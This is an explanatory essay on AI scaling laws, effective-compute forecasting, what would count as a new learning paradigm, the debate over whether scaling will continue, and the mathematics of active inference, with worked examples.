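# New Learning Paradigms in AI and Forecasts Based on Scaling

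## What scaling is, how forecasts use it, and what would count as a new paradigm

Scaling, in artificial intelligence (AI), means improving a system by using more computing power, more data and more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) while keeping the method broadly the same. According to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, scale has been the dominant cause of recent progress. The inputs to scaling have grown at fairly steady rates for more than a decade, and most forecasts of AI extend those rates forward. Some researchers think that the present way of building AI will stop producing progress, or that a better one will overtake it, and they call such a change a new paradigm. If they are right, a forecast based on the old trends could be too high if progress stalls while researchers look for a new method, or too low if progress jumps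 once they find one.

### How present systems learn

Training a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and its competitors, begins with pretraining. The developer starts with a neural network with random parameters and feeds it text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in the text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that actually comes next, calculates how each parameter contributed to the error, and adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce it. This procedure is called gradient descent. The training compute of a run is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it uses.

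The network is nearly always a transformer, a design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer's representation of each token draws on the tokens before it through attention, a mechanism that learns how much weight to give each one. During training, a transformer can process all the tokens in a passage at once. The leading earlier design for text, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), had to process them in order, which made it slow to train on large collections.

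Reinforcement learning (RL) is learning by trial and error from a reward signal. After pretraining, developers now give the model tasks whose answers a program can check, such as a coding exercise with tests or a mathematics problem with a known solution. The model tries many times, and training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. In *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, the news outlet Transformer credits this stage with much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use, but notes that most of what the models know still comes from pretraining on human data.

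The newest ingredient is reasoning at the time of use. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and more steps tend to give better answers but cost more to run. OpenAI released the first such models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. In the tests behind Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, switching on extended reasoning in Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its output 10 to 20 times as long.

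### A scaling law and its diminishing returns

A scaling law is an equation, fitted to many training runs, that predicts how well a model will perform from the resources that went into it. The best-known one for pretraining comes from a 2022 study by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained more than 400 language models and named the law's showpiece model Chinchilla:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, which measures prediction error. It is the average, over a body of text, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each next token. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with an infinite model and infinite data because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^a is the loss added by the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the loss added by limited data. A and B set the size of these two terms,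 and the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a published plot and found that the original fit was faulty because the fitting program had stopped too early. The corrected values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658. With these values, the best use of a fixed compute budget is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter, and the model and the data should be enlarged together as the budget grows. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) found that the original study's parameter counts were ambiguous by up to 15.2%, but refitting the law under each reading still gave roughly 20 tokens per parameter.

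The table applies the corrected equation to four models at that ratio. It uses the standard approximation that training takes six operations per parameter per token.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Predicted loss | Improvement on the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10^20 | 2.530 | – |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10^22 | 2.131 | 0.399 |
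| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 | 1.955 | 0.176 |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | 1.878 | 0.077 |

Each row uses a hundred times as much compute as the one above it, but reduces the loss by less than half as much as the previous step did. A loss of 2.530 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among about 12.6 equally likely tokens. That number falls to 6.5 in the last row, and no amount of scaling could bring it below 6.2. The last two rows are extrapolations, since the largest models in the original experiments had about 16 billion parameters.

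A model's usefulness may not show diminishing returns even when its loss does. A small drop in average error may be enough to turn a failed proof into a correct one, and the equation doesn't predict which abilities appear at which loss. The equation also assumes a supply of fresh text. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) adds a term for overfitting, the harm from training too large a model for too long on the same data. Its formula reduces to the Chinchilla form when data are plentiful and the model reads each token once. As data become more expensive, the cheapest plan under the new formula shifts towards smaller models trained for more passes over a smaller dataset.

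### From growth rates to a date

Developers can lower a model's loss by improving their methods as well as by using more compute. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets developers reach a given result with less compute. In practice the term also covers better training data, which may account for much of the gain. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since some reference date. If this year's methods need a third of the compute that last year's did, a training run of 10^25 FLOP this year has an effective compute of 3 × 10^25 FLOP relative to last year.

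The growth of training compute is comparatively well measured. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Most of this growth comes from higher spending. Chip performance per dollar has risen by only about 1.5× a year since 2023, while the cost of training has risen by 3.5× a year.

Estimates of algorithmic progress are much less precise. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites published figures from 3× to 60× a year. Anson Ho, who surveyed the evidence in February 2026 for Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, gives a best guess of 10× a year with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×, and says the answer might change from one day to the next. Precise estimates are difficult because companies rarely disclose training compute, benchmarks stop being useful within a few years, and some of the fitted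 trends are based on only a handful of models. *The Price of Progress* (2025) uses prices to estimate progress. It finds that for open models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware, the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score fell by about 3× a year, though this measures the efficiency of running models and only indirectly that of training them. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* rejects the claims of exponential gains in training efficiency and puts the improvement in learning algorithms themselves at the transformer plus perhaps another 10× in total since 2018.

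*From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies the trends in hardware, investment and algorithms to get what it calls a conservative estimate of 10× growth a year in effective compute. Epoch AI's central figures, 5× for compute and 10× for algorithms, would give 50×. To turn a growth rate into a date, a forecaster chooses the effective compute at which some ability should appear, say a thousand times today's, and calculates how long growth will take to reach it. At 10× a year that takes three years, and at 50× about 21 months. The calculation holds only if the relation between effective compute and ability stays the same over that period, and a new paradigm could change that relation.

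### What counts as a new paradigm

The word "paradigm" comes from the historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn, who published *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* in 1962. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, he used it in two senses. In the wide sense, a paradigm is everything a scientific community shares, including theories, instruments, values and even metaphysics. In the narrow sense, it is an exemplary piece of work that later researchers copy, such as Lavoisier's use of the balance in chemistry. Most of the time scientists do "normal science", in which they use the paradigm's familiar methods to solve the puzzles it supplies. When troublesome anomalies pile up, scientists lose confidence in the paradigm and may adopt a rival. Some earlier achievements may be lost in such a revolution, and Kuhn thought the old and new science were "incommensurable",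 meaning that no common measure exists for comparing them.

AI writers use "paradigm" far more loosely than Kuhn did. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) describes reinforcement learning for reasoning as "an additional paradigm" that emerged in 2024. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called it "a powerful new paradigm that is early on the scaling curve" in a passage quoted in Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*. Kuhn would probably have called it normal science, since nobody had to give up pretraining, transformers or gradient descent to adopt it. The Astral Codex Ten post *New Paradigms Won't Save You* treats being a new paradigm as a matter of degree. It lists landmarks from 1950s neural networks to the reasoning models of 2024 and frames the question as "how much of a new paradigm" human-level AI would require.

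Forecasters need a definition of "new paradigm" that is stricter than the industry's and less demanding than Kuhn's. Here it means a change in what a system learns from, what it optimises or how it updates itself, large enough that trends measured on the old method may not apply to the new one. Many novel changes don't qualify because they don't disturb any trend.

The smallest kind of change is an efficiency improvement, such as better filtering of training data. It reduces the compute needed for a given result and is already part of the trend in algorithmic progress. A new training stage adds a step to the existing sequence, as reinforcement learning on checkable tasks did. A new architecture rearranges the computations inside the network but may leave the data, the objective and gradient descent unchanged. The deepest change is a new learning rule or objective, such as adjusting the network's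 parameters by a method other than gradient descent or training it to do something other than predict the next token.

Many proposals for this deepest change involve a world model, a learned model that predicts what will happen next, usually given an action. An agent with a good world model can try out actions in simulation before choosing one. World models are compatible with several learning rules, and a language model may already contain a partial one. The proposals differ from language modeling because their main training goal is to predict the world rather than text.

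### Deep learning, the transformer and reasoning models

Deep learning, which took over computer vision from about 2012, meets the definition most clearly. Engineers had previously designed by hand the features that an image classifier should look for. The builders of medical expert systems in the 1970s had worked similarly, questioning doctors and writing down their rules. Deep networks learned the features from raw data. Neural networks and gradient descent already existed, but the source of the system's knowledge had changed, and the trend in compute changed with it. *From AGI to ASI* estimates that computing power per dollar improves by about 1.5× a year over the long run. A forecaster in 2010 who assumed flat budgets would therefore have expected training compute to grow about 60-fold in a decade. Epoch AI measures growth of 4.4× a year since 2010, which compounds to well over a million-fold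 over a decade. Most of that growth came from higher spending.

The transformer is a harder case because it changed the architecture while developers kept training models to predict text by gradient descent. The growth of training compute did not visibly jump after 2017, but the return on that compute did change. In experiments that Epoch AI describes, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16, so its advantage grew with scale. Those runs are tiny by current standards, and extending the comparison to frontier models means extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude. One estimate in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), based on 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023, is that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months. That estimate fits one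 steady exponential to the years before and after the transformer, so it cannot reveal a break and is weak evidence that none occurred. On the definition above, the transformer was a major advance within a paradigm, although it steepened the curve that forecasters now extend.

Reasoning models changed part of what AI systems learn from, since their reinforcement learning uses the model's own attempts as well as human text. Epoch AI estimated that the older GPT-4o would have needed roughly 10× more pretraining to match o1 and related models on science and mathematics benchmarks, though the estimates varied widely. That gain is plausibly larger than the transformer's on the same tests, yet the reasoning models probably used less than 20% more training compute. The benefit was uneven, with essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks and hardly any at guessing where a photograph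 was taken. Progress on Epoch AI's combined index of capabilities still sped up. The best models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning, while training compute has stayed on its earlier trend. Forecasters would have noticed little change by extrapolating inputs, and would have underestimated progress by extrapolating benchmark scores. Reasoning models are a modest paradigm change that has since become part of the present approach.

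### Methods that add to scaling and methods that displace it

Developers added reasoning training to pretrained transformers, which gave them two more ways to use compute, in reinforcement learning and when the model is run. RAND concluded that companies with hundreds of thousands of advanced chips could use the same discoveries to train still stronger models. The publication Transformer reports that Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who worked on the 2012 image classifier AlexNet, says the age of scaling has given way to another age of research, but "just with big computers". Even a new learning rule could fit this pattern if it too improved with more chips and data.

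A method displaces scaling when differences in compute no longer explain why some systems are better than others. One example would be a learner that matched today's best models on a single desktop machine and gained little from adding a second machine. Forecasters could then infer very little about the next system from the growth of data centres.

Effective compute still works as a measure when a new method adds to the old one, because we can ask how much of the old kind of training would have matched the new result. If a new method truly replaces the old one, that question may have no answer, because the old method might not reach the result at any scale. The ratio between the two then cannot be calculated, which is an example of Kuhn's missing common measure. Epoch AI warns of a mild form of this problem that already exists: when the gain from reasoning is very large, the equivalent pretraining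 run may be purely fictional, because there is not enough data to carry it out.

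## The case that scaling will continue or absorb its successor

Many people at the largest AI laboratories expect the trends behind current forecasts to continue. Some think the present approach will reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost all cognitive tasks as well as a human, without any fundamentally new ideas. Others think the approach will need one or two new ideas, but expect the laboratories to find them and run them on the computers they already have. If either group is right, a forecast that extends the present trend would be roughly correct.

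### Amodei's hypothesis

Dario Amodei holds the strong version of this view. In *Dario Amodei*, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that he still believed what he wrote in his 2017 document "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He argued in that document that clever new methods matter little compared with a few basic things: the amount of compute, the quantity, quality and breadth of data, the length of training, and an objective that can keep scaling, such as next-token prediction or reaching a goal in reinforcement learning. He also listed two techniques for keeping the calculations numerically stable.

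Amodei says that reinforcement learning now scales as pretraining did. Each doubling of training time adds about the same number of points to scores on mathematics contests and many other tasks. He also expects the skills to generalise, because he saw this happen with OpenAI's early models. GPT-1, trained on a narrow collection of fiction, did poorly on other kinds of text, but GPT-2, trained on a broad sample of the web, could continue patterns that were not in its training data. Reinforcement learning began with mathematics contests and has since spread to code and many other tasks, and Amodei thinks this added breadth will have the same effect. He gives a 90% chance to "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. His one fundamental doubt is about tasks whose results are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.

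Patel objected that nobody has published a scaling law for this kind of reinforcement learning. He also asked why a system that could learn as people do would need custom practice environments to learn ordinary office software. Amodei conceded that models need far more data than people and called this a puzzle, but guessed that it doesn't matter. He placed pretraining somewhere between human evolution and human learning, since a brain starts with inherited structure and a model starts with random numbers. The comparison may explain why training takes so much data, but it gives no reason to think more training will close the gap.

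### Predicted walls and the extrapolation argument

One can expect the trend to continue without accepting Amodei's account of why it exists. The extrapolation argument is that AI ability has risen steadily as the inputs have grown, people who predicted an end to this have repeatedly been wrong, and nobody can say when it will end, so the trend is the best guide to the next few years.

Amodei wrote in June 2026 that scaling laws have more than a decade of evidence behind them. He noted that models could hardly write one sensible line of code four years earlier and now write most of the code at the big AI developers. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* quotes him as saying in January that if the exponential continues, AI must overtake people at nearly every task within a few years. The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back* reports that Altman, the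 head of OpenAI, called betting against the scaling of language models "quite misguided".

The critics' record is poor. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, coined the phrase "deep learning is hitting a wall" in March 2022 (The Obsolete Newsletter, *Is deep learning actually hitting a wall?*), and ChatGPT came out eight months later. In April 2024, he argued that language models had reached diminishing returns. Others worried that developers would run out of text. Demis Hassabis told Alex Kantrowitz in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs* (2026) that there was some truth to the worry, but that developers had found ways to get more from existing data and architectures.

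The scare of late 2024 is harder to dismiss. OpenAI's next large model, Orion, matched GPT-4 after a fifth of its training, but its improvement over GPT-4 was much smaller than GPT-4's over GPT-3, according to Foundation Capital's *Has AI scaling hit a limit?*. Returns to pretraining may have been falling. Overall progress on Epoch AI's index still sped up, because OpenAI had by then released its first reasoning models. Since progress continued partly because developers changed the method, the episode is better evidence for a trend in AI ability than for a trend in what any one method can do.

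A common objection to extrapolation is that every exponential curve eventually flattens into an S shape, called a sigmoid. The blogger Scott Alexander accepts this in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, but thinks it is of little use unless the critic can say when the flattening will start. Random Chaos' *Why 'all exponentials become sigmoids' is a weak argument against AI scaling* lists his examples, which include official solar power forecasts that were too low year after year, and a Wharton School paper that fitted a sigmoid to data on the length of tasks AI can complete, just before the next model appeared.

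The best objection comes from *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Nobody takes the growth of a company such as Tesla in its fastest years and extends it until the company takes over the world economy, because we know what would stop it. A forecast for AI likewise needs a cause that will keep the trend going, and neither a chart of past growth nor a list of failed predictions that the trend would end supplies one. Those predictions could all have failed even if there is a real limit still ahead.

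Extrapolation has a causal basis in the short term because developers are still adding compute, and the fitted scaling laws predict how more compute affects a model's loss. But most of the growth in compute comes from higher spending. If the cost of training kept rising by 3.5× a year, it would be about 525 times higher after five years. Extrapolation is therefore much safer over two or three years than over ten.

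### The Bitter Lesson and its author's doubts

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, gave the best-known historical argument for relying on computation. He claimed that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use a great deal of computation proved most effective in the end, because computation keeps getting cheaper. In his account, researchers tend to build their own knowledge of a problem into a system, which helps at first, but progress then levels off and a rival system based on search or learning overtakes it.

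In chess, the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of the game. Search also succeeded in Go about 20 years later, in programs that learned by playing against themselves. In a 1970s speech recognition competition sponsored by DARPA, the US defence research agency, statistical models beat systems that used knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Deep learning later relied on even less human knowledge in both speech recognition and computer vision.

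These cases leave room for some built-in structure. Sutton notes that modern vision networks keep convolution, which assumes that the same pattern can appear anywhere in an image. The more important question is whether language models follow the lesson or violate it. Amodei says his hypothesis is basically the same as Sutton's. But in *Richard Sutton* (September 2025), Sutton told Patel that language models use large amounts of human knowledge as well as massive computation. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), Sutton called language models both a positive and a negative example of the lesson. He said that they scaled enormously by absorbing the internet, but that the internet is finite and the world is far bigger.

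Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks weakens this criticism because the model learns from its own attempts, but people still choose the tasks and build the checkers. Sutton's history supports betting on computation more strongly than betting on language models, because in each of his cases, methods that relied on computation outperformed the approach most researchers favored at the time.

### Alexander's absorption argument

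Alexander, in the Astral Codex Ten post *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026), argues that the trend could survive even if language models stop improving. His argument runs as follows:

1. In the past, new paradigms let scaling continue once the old one no longer turned scale into results efficiently.
2. Language models still turn scale into results, and while they do, the leading laboratories won't risk pursuing a replacement.
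3. If scaling hits a wall, the laboratories will spend a few months trying out proposals they already have lying around.
4. They can train the new method at full size almost at once. The transformer took five years to lead to ChatGPT, but most of that time went on scaling up, and the laboratories have now done that.
5. Progress will then resume from where it left off, at the same rate.

Alexander concludes that forecasters should extrapolate from language models even if AGI needs something else. He supports this by estimating a one-in-four chance that a new paradigm will arrive within three to five years.

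The laboratories are less passive than he suggests. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that DeepMind pursues both scaling and new architectures "with maximum force". In June 2026 OpenAI hired Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the 2017 transformer paper, who now leads its research on architectures, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Hires Google AI Veteran Noam Shazeer After $2.7B Character.AI Deal*. Shazeer had co-led Google's Gemini models, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer joins OpenAI after two-year return stint*, and Google had brought him back in 2024 as part of a $2.7 billion deal.

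Altman said in March 2026 that he would bet on finding another architecture that improves on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on the LSTM. OpenAI could scale such an architecture as it scaled the transformer, so his bet need not be the retreat from scaling that Marcus describes in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*. Laboratories are already searching for new approaches, which counts against Alexander's claim that they will wait for a stall. But it supports his conclusion, because a laboratory that is already searching should be able to switch sooner.

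In Y Combinator's *Demis Hassabis*, a conversation from April 2026, Hassabis put the odds that one or two big ideas are still missing at "about 50-50". The unsolved problems he named include continual learning (retaining what is learned during use), long-term reasoning and some aspects of memory, but he could not imagine the present components being a dead end. Three months earlier he had told Kantrowitz that, if pushed, he leaned towards needing one or two more breakthroughs. He still expects AGI around 2030, so he evidently doesn't think finding the missing ideas would take long. These are one well-placed person's judgements, and his company benefits if people believe that research talent will decide the race.

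### Ideas, computers and the rate of progress

A few months of searching will be enough only if one of the available ideas works. genfutures' *The Post-Transformer Era* quotes Ilya Sutskever complaining that scaling "sucked out all the air in the room" and left the field with more companies than ideas. Several researchers with rival ideas have also left the big labs to develop them elsewhere. But the labs can rehire them, and the labs' models may soon help with the search. Adam Marblestone, who runs the research organisation Convergent Research, told Transformer that a scaled-up model might invent a way to learn continually "because it's a researcher", though he doubts this will happen soon.

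Developers have already partly absorbed one rival design. *Nvidia's Open Salvo, OpenAI's Amazon Deal, Grok Cuts Video Prices* describes Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, which combines transformer layers with Mamba-2, a design that keeps a compact running summary of the text instead of looking back at every earlier token. But the result is still a large language model, so Mamba-2 was easy to absorb.

A new learning rule would be harder to absorb because it might not need the same resources. Khurram Javed, who founded the company Oak Lab with Sutton, told Sequoia Capital that developers would have to train a new model from scratch to use the pair's algorithms. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten, citing the researcher Steven Byrnes, similarly objects that it may not be possible to convert a system that learned by imitation into one that keeps learning. Oak Lab's long-term target is a trillion-parameter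 system that runs on 20 watts, which Javed says is impossible with current hardware but could become possible in five to ten years. If it did, a company without a data centre could train a competitive system, and the laboratories' computers would be less of an advantage. World models pose a different problem. According to Transformer, they need data such as first-person video of everyday tasks, which is much harder to collect than text, and spare chips would not solve that.

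Existing investments could also lock laboratories into current methods. A company that has spent heavily on chips has a reason to prefer methods that suit them, and might abandon a promising method because it runs badly on them. Sutton told Patel that researchers get "locked into" approaches based on human knowledge and then lose to methods that scale better. Google's history shows that lock-in at one company need not hold back the whole field. Its researchers introduced the transformer while the company was committed to reinforcement learning, and OpenAI turned transformers into ChatGPT. Lock-in would delay the whole field only if every well-equipped company made the same mistake, which is the situation Sutskever describes.

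Alexander says least about why progress should resume at the same rate, and past changes of method don't support that claim. Deep learning, the transformer and reasoning models each steepened some trend that forecasters follow. If the next change did the same, extrapolation would give forecasts that were too low. But developers in 2012 spent very little and had room to spend far more. A method that arrived after spending had levelled off might bring one large jump, as laboratories applied it to the computers they already had, and then slower growth than before.

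## Active inference: how the theory works

Active inference is a theory of how brains perceive and act, and a way of building artificial agents. The neuroscientist Karl Friston developed it from his free energy principle, which he introduced about twenty years ago. An active inference agent has a single probabilistic model of its surroundings. It perceives, learns and chooses actions by minimising free energy, a quantity it calculates from this model.

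Unlike a language model, an active inference agent learns from its own observations instead of human text, minimises free energy instead of next-token error, and can in principle update its beliefs for as long as it runs.

### From Bayes' rule to variational free energy

The agent can't see the state of the world directly. It receives observations, such as camera images or test results, and has to work out which hidden states caused them. Its model supplies two sets of probabilities for this. The prior, p(s), is the probability of each hidden state s before the agent observes anything. The likelihood, p(o|s), is the probability of observation o if s is the true state. Multiplying them gives p(o,s), the probability that the state and the observation occur together. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, which is the probability of each state after the observation:

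p(s|o) = p(o,s) / p(o)

*Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (Bert de Vries, 2026) gives a medical example. A disease affects 1% of people, and a test comes back positive for 95% of those who have it and 15% of those who don't. A patient who tests positive has only about a 6% chance of being ill, because healthy people are so much more common.

The hard part of Bayes' rule is p(o), the total probability of the observation, which requires adding up p(o,s) over every possible state. In the medical example there are only two states. In a model with 80 unknowns that can each take ten values, the sum has 10^80 terms. The agent therefore starts with an approximate belief, q(s), and improves it step by step. It measures its progress by the variational free energy:

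F = E_q[ln q(s) − ln p(o,s)]

E_q means the average over hidden states, weighted by q. The agent knows both q and p(o,s), so it can calculate F without knowing p(o). Since p(o,s) equals p(s|o) times p(o), we can rewrite the formula as

F = E_q[ln q(s) − ln p(s|o)] − ln p(o) = KL[q(s) || p(s|o)] − ln p(o)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the agent's belief is from the exact posterior. It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. The remaining term, −ln p(o), is the surprisal, which is large when the observation has low probability under the model. Free energy is therefore an upper bound on surprisal.

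Once an observation has arrived, changing q can't change its surprisal. Any change in q that lowers F must therefore lower the KL divergence by the same amount, which brings the belief closer to the exact posterior. Minimising free energy is approximate Bayesian inference because the agent approaches the answer that Bayes' rule would give without calculating it. The table shows this for the patient who tested positive.

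| Belief that the patient is ill | Free energy | Excess over the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (ignoring the test) | 1.879 | 0.034 |
| 6% (the Bayesian answer) | 1.845 | 0 |
| 50% | 2.589 | 0.744 |
| 95% (mistaking the test's sensitivity for the chance of illness) | 4.320 | 2.475 |

This method is not specific to Friston's theory. Physicists developed it, and machine learning researchers use it when they maximise the "evidence lower bound", which is −F. Gershman (2019), in *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?*, points out that if q can be any distribution, minimising F gives exactly the same answer as Bayes' rule. Practical systems restrict q to keep the calculation manageable, for example by treating a person's height and weight as independent, but this causes systematic errors.

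Learning works the same way as perception. The agent treats the parameters of its own model as further hidden quantities and adjusts its beliefs about them to lower F. Acting is different, because actions affect observations that the agent doesn't have yet.

### Expected free energy

To choose between plans, the agent gives each one a score called its expected free energy:

G(plan) = −E[ln p̃(o)] − E[information gain]

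Both averages are over the observations the agent expects if it follows the plan, and lower scores are better. The distribution p̃(o) gives higher probability to outcomes the agent prefers, so the first term is small for plans that probably lead to those outcomes. The information gain is the KL divergence between the agent's belief after an observation and its belief before. A plan therefore gets a better score if the agent expects to learn from it.

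Using a probability distribution to describe preferences is odd. The idea began as an answer to the objection that, if organisms minimise surprise, they should shut themselves in a dark room where nothing unexpected happens. Romain Brette, in *What is computational neuroscience?*, explains that, in the theory, goals are built into an organism's expectations. An animal expects to have food, so a dark room without any would surprise it. Gershman notes that likely and desirable are different things, since someone born into poverty may well expect to lack basic goods. The engineered agents discussed here avoid confusing the two by using separate distributions, p̃ for what the agent prefers and p for what it predicts.

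Many papers divide the score differently. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries, 2026) writes it as risk plus ambiguity minus novelty. Risk is the divergence between the states the agent predicts and those it prefers. Ambiguity is how uncertain the agent's observations would be even if it knew the state, so minimising ambiguity leads it to prefer a well-lit room to a foggy one. Novelty is the expected information gain about the model's parameters. The versions in the literature are not always equivalent, so "active inference" refers to a family of closely related objectives.

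### One cycle, with two levers

*Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025) describes the full cycle for an agent with a finite number of states, observations and actions. The agent stores one table with the probability of each observation in each state, and another with the probability of each next state after each action. It also has a preference distribution and a list of possible plans.

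Suppose the agent faces two levers. Lever A pays half the time, and the agent knows this. Lever B either always pays or never pays, and the agent assigns a probability of 0.4 to "always". The agent prefers to be paid, so ln p̃ is lower by c for not being paid than for being paid.

1. **Perceiving.** The agent updates its belief about the hidden state to lower F. It hasn't pulled either lever yet, so its belief about lever B stays at 0.4 for "always" and 0.6 for "never".
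2. **Planning.** The agent calculates G for each lever. Lever A has an expected cost of 0.5c and can't teach the agent anything, so its score is 0.5c. Lever B has a higher expected cost, 0.6c, but a single pull would settle which kind of lever it is. The expected information gain is all the uncertainty that the pull removes, which is −0.4 ln 0.4 − 0.6 ln 0.6 = 0.673 nats (a nat is a unit of information, about 1.44 bits). Lever B's score is therefore 0.6c − 0.673.
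3. **Acting.** The agent turns the scores into probabilities, making each plan's probability proportional to e^(−G). Torresan and colleagues also count how well each plan fits the observations so far, and their agent then takes the action with the highest total probability.
4. **Learning.** The agent uses the result to update its model. If lever B pays, its belief in "always" rises from 0.4 to 1, and if not, it falls to 0. In most problems a single observation shifts the tables only slightly.

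The choice depends on c:

| Cost of not being paid | Score for lever A | Score for lever B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 2 | 1.0 | 0.527 | B (62% probability) |
| c = 10 | 5.0 | 5.327 | A (58% probability) |

The agent switches at c = 6.73, where the extra expected loss from pulling lever B, 0.1c, equals the value of what the agent would learn. After one pull of lever B, the information term disappears because a second pull would reveal nothing new, so the agent then chooses based only on its preferences.

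### Reinforcement learning and exploration bonuses

An agent trained by reinforcement learning (RL) tries to maximise its expected total reward. With one pull left, it would choose lever A, which gives a reward more often, and multiplying all its rewards by five would not change this choice. The active inference agent changes its choice when c rises from 2 to 10, because its preferences grow while the information gain stays at 0.673. The scale of the preferences therefore affects how much weight the agent gives to exploration.

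RL agents need a way to explore too. Many add randomness to their actions. Others receive an exploration bonus, an extra reward for actions that should teach them something. The designer has to weight the bonus against the main reward, and the best weight varies between tasks. With levers A and B, an RL agent that loses 1 when it isn't paid and gets a bonus of w per nat of information gained behaves exactly like an active inference agent with c = 1/w. Nuijten and de Vries (2026) show in *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models* that, in general, dividing the preferences by a number has the same effect as multiplying the information gain by it. They used a single scale for four small control problems, but expect the right scale to change on larger ones, because the information gain grows with the size of the model and the preferences don't.

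Somebody still has to choose an active inference agent's preferences and their scale, which weakens one of the main arguments for the theory. De Vries argues that RL depends on a reward function that somebody has to design, which is notoriously difficult, while active inference always minimises the same quantity. But in the experiments by Nuijten and de Vries, the agent's preferences were the reward function of the task. The stronger part of his argument is that an active inference agent's curiosity depends on what it doesn't know, so it fades as the agent learns, and the designer doesn't have to schedule it.

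Pure reward maximisation can also produce curiosity. Gershman notes that an agent making a series of decisions will value information as a means to later rewards. With two pulls left, an RL agent that keeps track of its own uncertainty would try lever B first and return to lever A if B didn't pay. This earns 1.1 payments on average, against 1.0 for pulling lever A twice. The active inference agent with c = 2 tries lever B even on its last pull, when it can no longer use what it learns. Whether that is a flaw depends on how long the agent will go on working. A robot in an unfamiliar building will probably benefit from knowledge that lies beyond its planning horizon, and a built-in preference for information can lead it to that knowledge with less computation than planning that far ahead.

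### Control as inference

Active inference also resembles control as inference, or planning as inference, which researchers developed within control theory and RL. The designer turns rewards into probabilities, as active inference does with preferences, and the agent infers which actions are likely given that it succeeds. The standard version has no term for information gain. It also has a flaw called optimistic inference, in which the agent assumes success and so partly assumes that chance events will go its way.

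Plain inference can favor a lever with a higher expected cost. Suppose that not being paid has a cost of 10 and that a third lever, C, always has a cost of 1. Lever A has an expected cost of 5, so lever C is better. Plain inference scores each lever by −ln E[e^(−cost)], which is 1 for lever C and about 0.69 for lever A, so it ranks lever A as better. The calculation gives almost no weight to the half of cases in which lever A doesn't pay.

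In 2024 Miguel Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues corrected this by adding a term to the free energy. In *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (2026), Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues built on that work and identified exactly which terms separate the methods. Each term is an entropy, a measure of how uncertain a probability distribution is. All the methods start from the free energy of a model that includes the agent's preferences.

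| Method | Entropy terms that it adds |
|---|---|
| Plain inference | None |
| Maximising expected reward | Plus the entropy of the action, given the state |
| Minimising risk | As for expected reward, minus the entropy of the next state, given the current state and action |
| Active inference | As for minimising risk, plus twice the entropy of the observation given the state and parameters, minus its entropy given the state alone |

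On this account, all four methods can use the same model and preferences, and only the added entropies are specific to active inference.

### A distinct method or a restatement?

Critics say active inference mostly renames existing ideas. Gershman calls its approach to planning "a notational variant of Bayesian decision theory", provided that the preferences match the agent's utilities. In *Distributional Active Inference*, Akgül, Baykal and colleagues (2026) write that attempts to apply it in AI have "largely rederived familiar information-theoretic exploration heuristics" and have brought no major practical gains over the best RL. Their derivation reduces active inference to learning a model of the environment and then searching for a policy that earns high reward while keeping its actions varied. This objective has no term for information gain about the model, so it leaves out what many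 supporters regard as the most important part. They still think the theory is useful and build an RL algorithm on it.

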